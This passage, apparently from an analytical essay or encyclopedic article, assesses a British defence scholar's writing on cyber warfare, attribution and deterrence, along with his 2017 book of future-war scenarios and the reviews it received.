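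They thought this had two bad effects. The lack of limits attracts aggressors, who can pursue religious, economic or political goals at little risk. It also distorts the defence. Without a political view of what needs protecting and why, frightening stories about a "cyber Pearl Harbor" dominate the debate, and military commanders and technical experts seem to have the answers. A government may then treat a crime as an attack, or conflate spying with war, which would put most countries in a state of conflict at once.

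They proposed extending politics, ethics and shared norms into cyberspace. They argued that governments should stop reacting to one incident at a time, "reclaim cyber warfare from the technologists", and find out where their own authority and competence end. They expected this to help with identifying attackers, with cooperation between departments, companies and allies, with international rules, and with language. Politics would also have to change, because the Clausewitzian model assumes that states dominate international affairs and that armed forces provide security, and neither holds as well online.

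Clausewitz only partly supports the argument Cornish and his colleagues made. Their 2010 report contains many examples of states apparently using cyber attacks for political ends, as he would have expected. They conceded that there was "plenty of politics" in these incidents but said that political constraint was missing. They wanted governments to control their own forces, which is Clausewitz's subject, but they also wanted rival governments to share a body of norms. Clausewitz had little faith in such norms and described international law and custom as limitations on force "hardly worth mentioning".

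Britain has created institutions through which ministers can direct cyber operations, and the Strategic Defence Review of 2025 announced a Cyber and Electromagnetic Command to bring together the armed forces' work in the field. Diplomacy has achieved less, despite efforts such as the UK–China talks in which Cornish took part. In July 2015 a United Nations group that included the United States, Russia and China agreed on voluntary norms, one of them against damaging another country's critical infrastructure. Cyberspace was then no longer quite *terra nullius*, but the norms did not stop hackers from cutting off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine that December. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

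Cornish and his co-authors could answer that norms take decades to become established, and they did expect treaties to come slowly and painfully. They also warned that their proposal carried a risk, because cyberspace may become a more valuable target for terrorists and others if states begin to assert political rights there. They asked whether that risk was worth taking but did not answer the question.

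### Ends, ways and means

Cornish and colleagues examined cyber warfare under the standard headings of ends (aims), ways (methods) and means (resources) to place it within national strategy.

They could say little about the ends of cyber warfare, because nobody had a settled account of why states or other groups would turn to it or hold back. In conventional war, a defender can usually infer the purpose of an attack from the attack itself. Online, a spy, a thief and a saboteur may all break into a network by the same method, and the spy may leave hidden code that someone can later use for sabotage.

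They set out five possibilities for the way cyber warfare might be used. It might replace other kinds of war. It might be a fifth field of battle beside land, sea, air and space, or only a support to those four, as radio is. It might be no more than a set of weapons. Or it might have no strategic purpose and amount to destruction for its own sake. They called none of these implausible, although their final definition favours the fifth battlefield and treats cyber attacks as something that usually accompanies other forms of pressure. Because the concept is so broad, cyber warfare is as hard as "hybrid warfare" to rank under the risk-based approach. In October 2010 the coalition nevertheless promised £650 million over four years for a national cyber security programme. The previous government's Office of Cyber Security had started with a budget of £130,000.

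They were more definite that attack was easier, quicker and usually cheaper than defence, which gave weak opponents a chance against strong ones. They quoted an analyst who believed that fewer than 600 people, with less than $50 million a year for two years, could prepare an attack that would paralyse the United States, whose annual defence budget was about $700 billion. They did not test this estimate, and it resembles the alarming anecdotes they wanted to get away from.

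Cyber warfare is conducted mainly with hardware and software, which Cornish and colleagues saw as different from ordinary weapons in three ways. They change very fast, they look like normal technology, whereas a tank is easy to tell from an earth mover, and people far outside government can obtain them. The speed of change, together with the attacker's advantage, could make crises more dangerous, because a government that fears losing its cyber weapons may use them early. Strategists had the same worry in the first years of nuclear weapons.

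The attacks on Marks & Spencer and other British retailers in spring 2025 support the claim about small actors better than the one about anonymity. Within three months police had arrested four suspects aged 17 to 20. If the police have the right people, a few individuals can badly disrupt a large company, as the 2010 report would suggest, but cannot count on staying hidden.

### Identifying the attacker

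The 2010 report discusses attribution, or identifying who carried out an attack, throughout. An attacker can operate from a second country through machines in a third, and lay a trail that implicates someone else. Even a correct technical trace may lead only to a computer, not to the official who gave the order. Without attribution, a government cannot be sure it is retaliating against the right target, and it cannot credibly threaten retaliation beforehand.

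Cornish and colleagues proposed that governments should accept a lower standard of proof for political purposes than an engineer or a court would demand. Asking who gained from an attack might identify the culprit "reasonably enough". Attackers could then no longer rely on a lack of technical proof for protection, and the doubt might deter some of them.

The first half of this is sensible, since governments act on incomplete intelligence all the time. Asking who gained is a poor method, though. In Estonia it points towards Russia but does not distinguish the Kremlin from patriotic hackers acting on their own. With Stuxnet it points to every state that wanted to slow Iran's nuclear programme. Someone could also exploit it by staging an attack to discredit the apparent beneficiary.

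Blagden, a scholar at the University of Exeter, argues that anonymity does not make it impossible to deter cyber attacks by threatening retaliation. He concentrates on coercion, in which one side harms the other to make it change its behaviour. A state that wants concessions has to let its victim know what it wants, which gives away much of its anonymity. The argument holds for threats and blackmail between states but is weaker for sabotage such as Stuxnet, whose makers needed Iran's centrifuges to break and had no reason to send a demand.

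### Thomas Rid's objection

Thomas Rid, a political scientist then at King's College London, attacked the idea of cyber war a little over a year after the Chatham House report. In *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, Rid (2012) argued that cyber war had never happened, was not happening and was unlikely to happen. He defined it as a potentially lethal, instrumental and political act of force carried out through malicious code, where "instrumental" means that the act is a means of making an opponent do something. These conditions come from Clausewitz, whom Cornish and his co-authors also used. Rid found no known case that met all of them. In his view, politically motivated cyber attacks were sophisticated versions of sabotage, espionage and subversion, which are as old as war but distinct from it.

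Unlike the Chatham House definition, Rid's can be used to rule events out. It excludes the Estonian attacks because they put nobody's life in danger. Stuxnet damaged machines, and Rid would call it sabotage.

The choice of "warfare" over "war" partly answers Rid's objection. Cornish and colleagues did not claim that a cyber war had taken place. They excluded espionage and ordinary crime, doubted that cyber attacks would often be decisive on their own, and criticised the idea of "bloodless" war as dangerous. Rid could have accepted most of that. But an action can only be warlike by comparison with war, so using the softer word still requires a standard, which they did not supply. They also complained that terms such as "logic bomb" were lazy borrowings that encouraged military responses to what might be merely criminal acts. The same complaint applies to "cyber warfare". "Cyber power", the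 alternative they mentioned but did not adopt, would have avoided Rid's objection almost entirely, but it is even vaguer.

Rid's test also has a weak point, lethality. Stone replied to him in *Cyber War Will Take Place* by distinguishing force, violence and killing, which people tend to conflate. Armies have often used force to destroy factories, bridges and equipment, and such an attack is still an act of war when the buildings are empty. If Stone is right, a cyber attack that wrecked a country's power stations for a political purpose could be an act of war even if nobody died. Stuxnet would then be a borderline case, and Estonia would still fall well short. Stone's reply therefore supports the possibility of cyber war, but not the broad category that Cornish and his co-authors defined.

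### The Oxford Handbook and deterrence

*The Oxford Handbook of Cyber Security* (2021), Cornish's largest work in the field, takes the wider view of 2009 and gives warfare a smaller place. He brought together 48 chapters on the technological, economic, commercial and strategic sides of the subject, with studies at national, regional and international level. Some of the old categories survive, with separate parts on extremism and terrorism, state-sponsored attacks, and technical and corporate security. In the part on states, Jon Lindsay writes on espionage, Ben Buchanan on cyber war, and Herbert Lin and Jaclyn Kerr on information warfare. The separate chapters avoid many of the problems with the 2010 definition, because each kind of activity can be judged by what it does.

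Cornish wrote the last chapter of that part himself. *The Deterrence and Prevention of Cyber Conflict* starts from the two kinds of deterrence that theorists distinguished during the Cold War. Under deterrence by punishment, the attacker expects painful retaliation. Under deterrence by denial, the attacker expects strong defences to make the attack fail or need more effort than success is worth. Cornish thinks deterrence still has value but needs rethinking before it can apply to the cyber era.

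This is more hopeful than the 2010 definition, which described attackers as nearly impossible to identify "and therefore deter". That inference was hasty, because only deterrence by threat of punishment depends on identifying the attacker. Deterrence by denial relies on good network defences, which discourage foreign intelligence services and teenagers alike. The 2009 report had already suggested this approach when it advised preparing for what any attacker could do. Denial also has limits, because no defence keeps out everyone and a persistent attacker loses little by trying again.

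Cornish also sees deterrence as a way of bringing politics into cyberspace. In his work on the ethics of cyber conflict, he has argued that cyber security should leave room for diplomacy, bargaining, compromise and moral judgement, and that thinking about deterrence can help make these possible. A government that wants to deter its opponents must decide what it will not tolerate and tell them, and engineers and soldiers cannot make that decision for it.

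## Technology and scenarios of future war

A government has to imagine an attack before it can deter it. Cornish tried to imagine future attacks for general readers in *2020: World of War*, which he wrote with Kingsley Donaldson, another former British Army officer, who worked in conflict resolution. Cornish and Donaldson (2017) set the book's seven scenarios only three years ahead and placed three essays on the state of international security around them. Several other specialists contributed, including three from the Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses in New Delhi.

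### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is a detailed account of how events could unfold from stated starting conditions. Each step must be plausible, but the account is not a claim that the events will happen. A forecast is a claim about what will happen or how likely it is, for example that China has a 5 per cent chance of blockading Taiwan by the end of next year. Anyone can score a forecaster by checking a run of such forecasts against events, but scenarios cannot be scored this way.

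Cornish and Donaldson's model was *The Third World War: August 1985*, a 1978 bestseller by General Sir John Hackett, a retired NATO commander. In Hackett's story, a war between NATO and the Soviet bloc destroys Birmingham and Minsk. He wanted to alarm Western governments into preparing, and warned readers that "nothing will happen exactly as we have shown here".

In *2020 World at War*, a review for the Royal Air Force's journal, MacIntyre writes that Cornish and Donaldson start from the premise that nobody can predict the future with certainty, but that it may be possible to see where a crisis is likely and avoid it before it becomes critical. To do this, a government needs a national strategy that sets out its aims, because otherwise it waits for each crisis and reacts.

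This is a good reason to have a strategy, but a weaker reason to write scenarios. A minister cannot tell from seven stories of disaster which one to pay to avoid, and the risk-based approach is meant for making that choice. Scenarios are more useful for plausible dangers that planners cannot yet calculate, the kind for which Cornish and Dorman had proposed strategic latency two years earlier.

### Taiwan by way of Australia

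The scenarios are all set while Donald Trump is campaigning for re-election, Britain is a few months from leaving the European Union, and Xi Jinping is completing his plans to restore China's greatness. In the third chapter, according to Abhijnan Rej's review for the Indian news site ThePrint, Xi intends to take Taiwan by force.

In one scenario, China uses Australia as a distraction while it moves on Taiwan, as Joshua Huminski explained in Diplomatic Courier. Refugees from the Middle East pass through Indonesia on their way to Australia, and Australia's harsh treatment of them has soured its relations with Indonesia. Chinese money and diplomacy have meanwhile turned Indonesia into an ally of Beijing. A ship from the Middle East sinks after passing through Indonesia, the Chinese navy deploys off the Australian coast, and the US Navy arrives to face it.

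One lesson is that a government watching only the Taiwan Strait would miss the start of the crisis. Another, which MacIntyre drew from the book, is that leaders who escalate a quarrel to win support at home need to prepare a way to back down without losing face.

Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, described the same scenario as a Chinese test of NATO's solidarity, but Australia is not a NATO member. Its defence treaty with the United States, signed in 1951, is separate from the alliance. Chinese pressure on Australia would therefore test American promises in the Pacific, and the European allies would have no treaty duty to help.

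The first half of this chain of events is more plausible than the second. Disputes over migrants sour relations between neighbours, and China uses trade and investment to win friends. It is harder to see why a government planning to invade Taiwan would first send warships thousands of kilometres south. The move might draw away some American ships, but it would also put the rest of the US Navy on alert.

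### A stolen warhead

In the South Asian scenario, Pakistan is close to civil war, and several of its army officers have defected to the Taliban. After a series of severe attacks in Kabul, investigators uncover a plan for a single catastrophic and decisive strike. While they are still working out the details, an al-Qaeda affiliate in Pakistan makes a credible claim to have a tactical nuclear weapon, a small warhead meant for battlefield use. The target turns out to be the Golden Temple in Amritsar, Sikhism's holiest site. The Indian cabinet considers a nuclear strike to destroy the weapon before the militants can use it.

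India has promised not to use nuclear weapons first. In the scenario, its ministers reason that the promise does not cover non-state groups, so they could strike first without breaking it. That reasoning is weak because the stolen warhead is in Pakistan and an Indian strike would kill Pakistanis. Pakistan's generals would see the strike as a nuclear attack on their country, whatever India had said about its target. The danger therefore comes as much from the gap in India's promise, which diplomats could discuss in peacetime, as from the theft.

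Business Standard's reviewer was surprised that an Indian cabinet would reconsider the promise at all. In August 2019, two years after the book appeared, India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, said the policy's future would depend on the circumstances.

### Cyberattack

In another scenario, armed forces have come to rely heavily on computers. When war breaks out, the Chinese state hacks into its opponent's military hardware and disables it. The scenario illustrates the danger of relying too much on technology, especially in conventional war. An advance blurb for the book described a larger version, in which China launches a cyberattack on the Pentagon while Russia invades the Arctic.

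In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that testers using fairly simple tools had taken control of American weapon systems under development and had mostly gone unnoticed. But testers work with permission and against one system at a time. An enemy would have to break into many systems beforehand, keep the access secret, perhaps for years, and hope that it still worked when it was needed.

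Cyber operations also appear in the book's last scenario, which combines several crises. The Middle East is falling apart, al-Qaeda has recovered, and a network of criminals and terrorists with advanced technology is at large in Europe. China and the United States confront each other in the South China Sea. Russia then moves from cyber operations in the Baltic states to a conventional invasion.

Cornish used a plainer form of the method in September 2018 at a conference he designed on military operations in cyberspace. According to Wilton Park's *Military operations in cyberspace (WP1635)*, two speakers, one of them military, first addressed the question "Is cyberspace a battlespace?" The participants then worked through a hypothetical operation phase by phase, from preventing conflict to choosing weapons, justifying their use, conducting the operation and calming the crisis. Although this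 format makes a poor story, it is probably a better exercise for officials because they must make a decision in each phase.

### What happened in 2020 and after

| Subject | In the book | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| China | Warships off Australia distract from a move on Taiwan | No such stand-off in 2020, though China restricted Australian exports. Chinese warships held live-fire exercises in the Tasman Sea in February 2025 |
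| South Asia | Militants obtain a nuclear weapon and India considers striking first | No theft. India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025 after gunmen killed 26 people in Kashmir |
| Cyberattack | China disables an opponent's military hardware | Russian intelligence spied on American government networks in 2020. Russia disabled satellite modems used by Ukrainian forces in February 2022 |
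| Russia | Cyber operations in the Baltic states, then invasion | No invasion in 2020. Russia invaded Ukraine on a full scale in February 2022 |
| United Kingdom | Part of Scotland declares independence and a new Hadrian's Wall goes up | Britain left the European Union in January 2020 and Scotland stayed in the United Kingdom |

The scenarios would make a poor forecast of 2020. Covid-19 was the great shock of that year, but none of the reviewers mentions a pandemic among the scenarios. Other studies of future security published since 2001 have done no better. They barely mentioned the growth of authoritarian government, Russia's new assertiveness or the global financial crisis, which some missed altogether.

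Cornish and Donaldson acknowledged that they had deliberately chosen worst cases, so their scenarios were not forecasts, and most worst cases never happen. The war that Hackett imagined for August 1985 did not break out either, but few people would call his book a failure for that reason. If governments prepare because of a warning, they may even help to prevent what it describes.

That defence can excuse too much, because it would allow no event to count against the book. The publisher also weakened it by advertising the paperback of Cornish and Donaldson's *2020* as a "credible and utterly convincing 20/20 vision" of that year. The premise about steering round crises also involves predicting at least where they are likely to arise, so it is fair to test the book on that.

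Cornish and Donaldson's 2017 scenarios have held up reasonably well. Kashmir, the seas around China and Russia's western border have all seen serious crises since then. The scenario of a Russian army crossing a European border is the most impressive, because British ministers had hoped for something better. In the foreword to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022), the Defence Secretary wrote of a conventional challenge that "we hoped our continent had left" in the past. However, Cornish and Donaldson were writing after the annexation of Crimea, and all three places were already well-known trouble spots.

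The steps within each scenario are a harder test, because a planner would act on them. In the cyber scenario, digital attack deprives an army of its equipment. Russia's attack on the Viasat satellite network, about an hour before its troops crossed into Ukraine, is a close parallel. It cut off many users, and operators in Germany lost remote contact with thousands of wind turbines. Ukrainian forces kept fighting by using other means of communication. Cornish and Donaldson were right about the vulnerability, but an army with a backup can survive the loss of a network. China may be preparing an attack closer to the one they describe. Since 2023, American agencies have reported Chinese hackers inside the networks of US infrastructure, including on the Pacific island of Guam, apparently waiting to disrupt it in a crisis.

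The last scenario combines several crises, which makes it less likely than any one of them alone. If four independent crises each had a one in ten chance of happening in a given year, all four would happen in the same year about once in ten thousand years. Readers tend to miss this because added detail makes a story more convincing, even though it makes the story less likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found the same error among professional forecasters in 1982. One group estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations between Moscow and Washington, while another estimated the probability of a break for any reason. The first group gave the higher estimate, although a break for any reason includes one that follows an invasion.

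Cornish and Donaldson could reply that their crises are connected. In the book, Vladimir Putin treats disorder elsewhere as an opportunity, so one crisis raises the chance of the next. This is a good reply, because a government that ranks dangers one at a time will tend to overlook such connections. Since 2023, the United States has had to supply air-defence missiles to Ukraine and the Middle East while keeping enough for a possible war over Taiwan. But a story cannot measure how strong the connections are.

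### What reviewers thought

MacIntyre was the warmest of the reviewers. He called the book "a must" for students of national strategy and thought it offered much more than a few worst-case scenarios. He valued how it immerses readers in a crisis and follows it to the end, a method teachers of strategy now use. He also credited Cornish with leading part of the revival of interest in national strategy. However, MacIntyre was not a detached judge, because he had earned his master's degree at Exeter's Strategy and Security Institute, which Cornish had helped to build up.

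Rej admired the local detail and found the scenarios plausible, but noted that the book's outlook was unavoidably British and called its alliance between al-Qaeda and the Islamic State unlikely. Business Standard found the book "outlandish" in places but still a knowing introduction to what might happen. It faulted Cornish and Donaldson for leaving out Russia's possible role in the 2016 American election. Major General Mungo Melvin assessed the book in *Book Review*, published in the journal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank.

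Huminski recommended the book to the White House and Congress, but he also made the most useful criticisms of it. He thought the scenarios were uneven and some of them too close to Tom Clancy's thrillers. He also complained that Cornish and Donaldson introduce climate change, population growth, financial instability and scarce resources, but then write mainly about hard power. MacIntyre disagreed, and listed mass migration and shortages of food and water among the forces behind the crises. Migration does matter in the Australian scenario, but even there refugees supply the pretext and the navies take over, which is roughly what Huminski objected to.

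### What technology can do for strategy

Seven years before the book, Cornish had written about a government's temptation to overrate its enemies. In *Technology, strategy and counterterrorism*, Cornish (2010) defined technology as the application of science and innovation, and strategy as the use of forces and resources to achieve political goals. The two have always influenced each other. He asked how far that relationship still helped a government such as Britain's against international terrorism, and suggested that a new and more complex understanding was emerging.

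He argued that such a government must keep a technological edge over the terrorists, avoid exaggerating what they can do, and make sure its strategy serves a coherent and persuasive political goal. The first two tasks are in tension, because an agency that wants money for better equipment has a strong incentive to make the enemy sound formidable.

The roadside bombs of Iraq and Afghanistan illustrate all three points. Western forces spent billions of dollars countering these cheap devices. When they jammed the radio signals that set off the bombs, insurgents switched to wires and pressure plates, so their advantage never lasted long. Jammers saved many lives, but they could not produce a political settlement that Afghans would support, and the Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021.

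*2020: World of War* does not fit the second task well. In its scenario, terrorists acquire a working nuclear weapon, and two jihadist movements that had been killing each other's members join forces. Worst-case scenarios are deliberately exaggerated, which does little harm if readers treat them as exercises, but a minister who bought equipment based on this one would make the mistake Cornish warned against in 2010.

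Cornish does not appear to have taken a public position on artificial intelligence, robotics or autonomous weapons. The University of Exeter lists the future of armed conflict among his fields, but none of these subjects. According to ThePrint, the 2017 book describes deep machine learning as one of several technologies that millions of people use for good and ill. The book's advance blurb said it would cover robotics, but the publisher's description of the paperback does not mention the subject. In his 2026 essay, Cornish approved of the army's planned mix of equipment, which includes drones.
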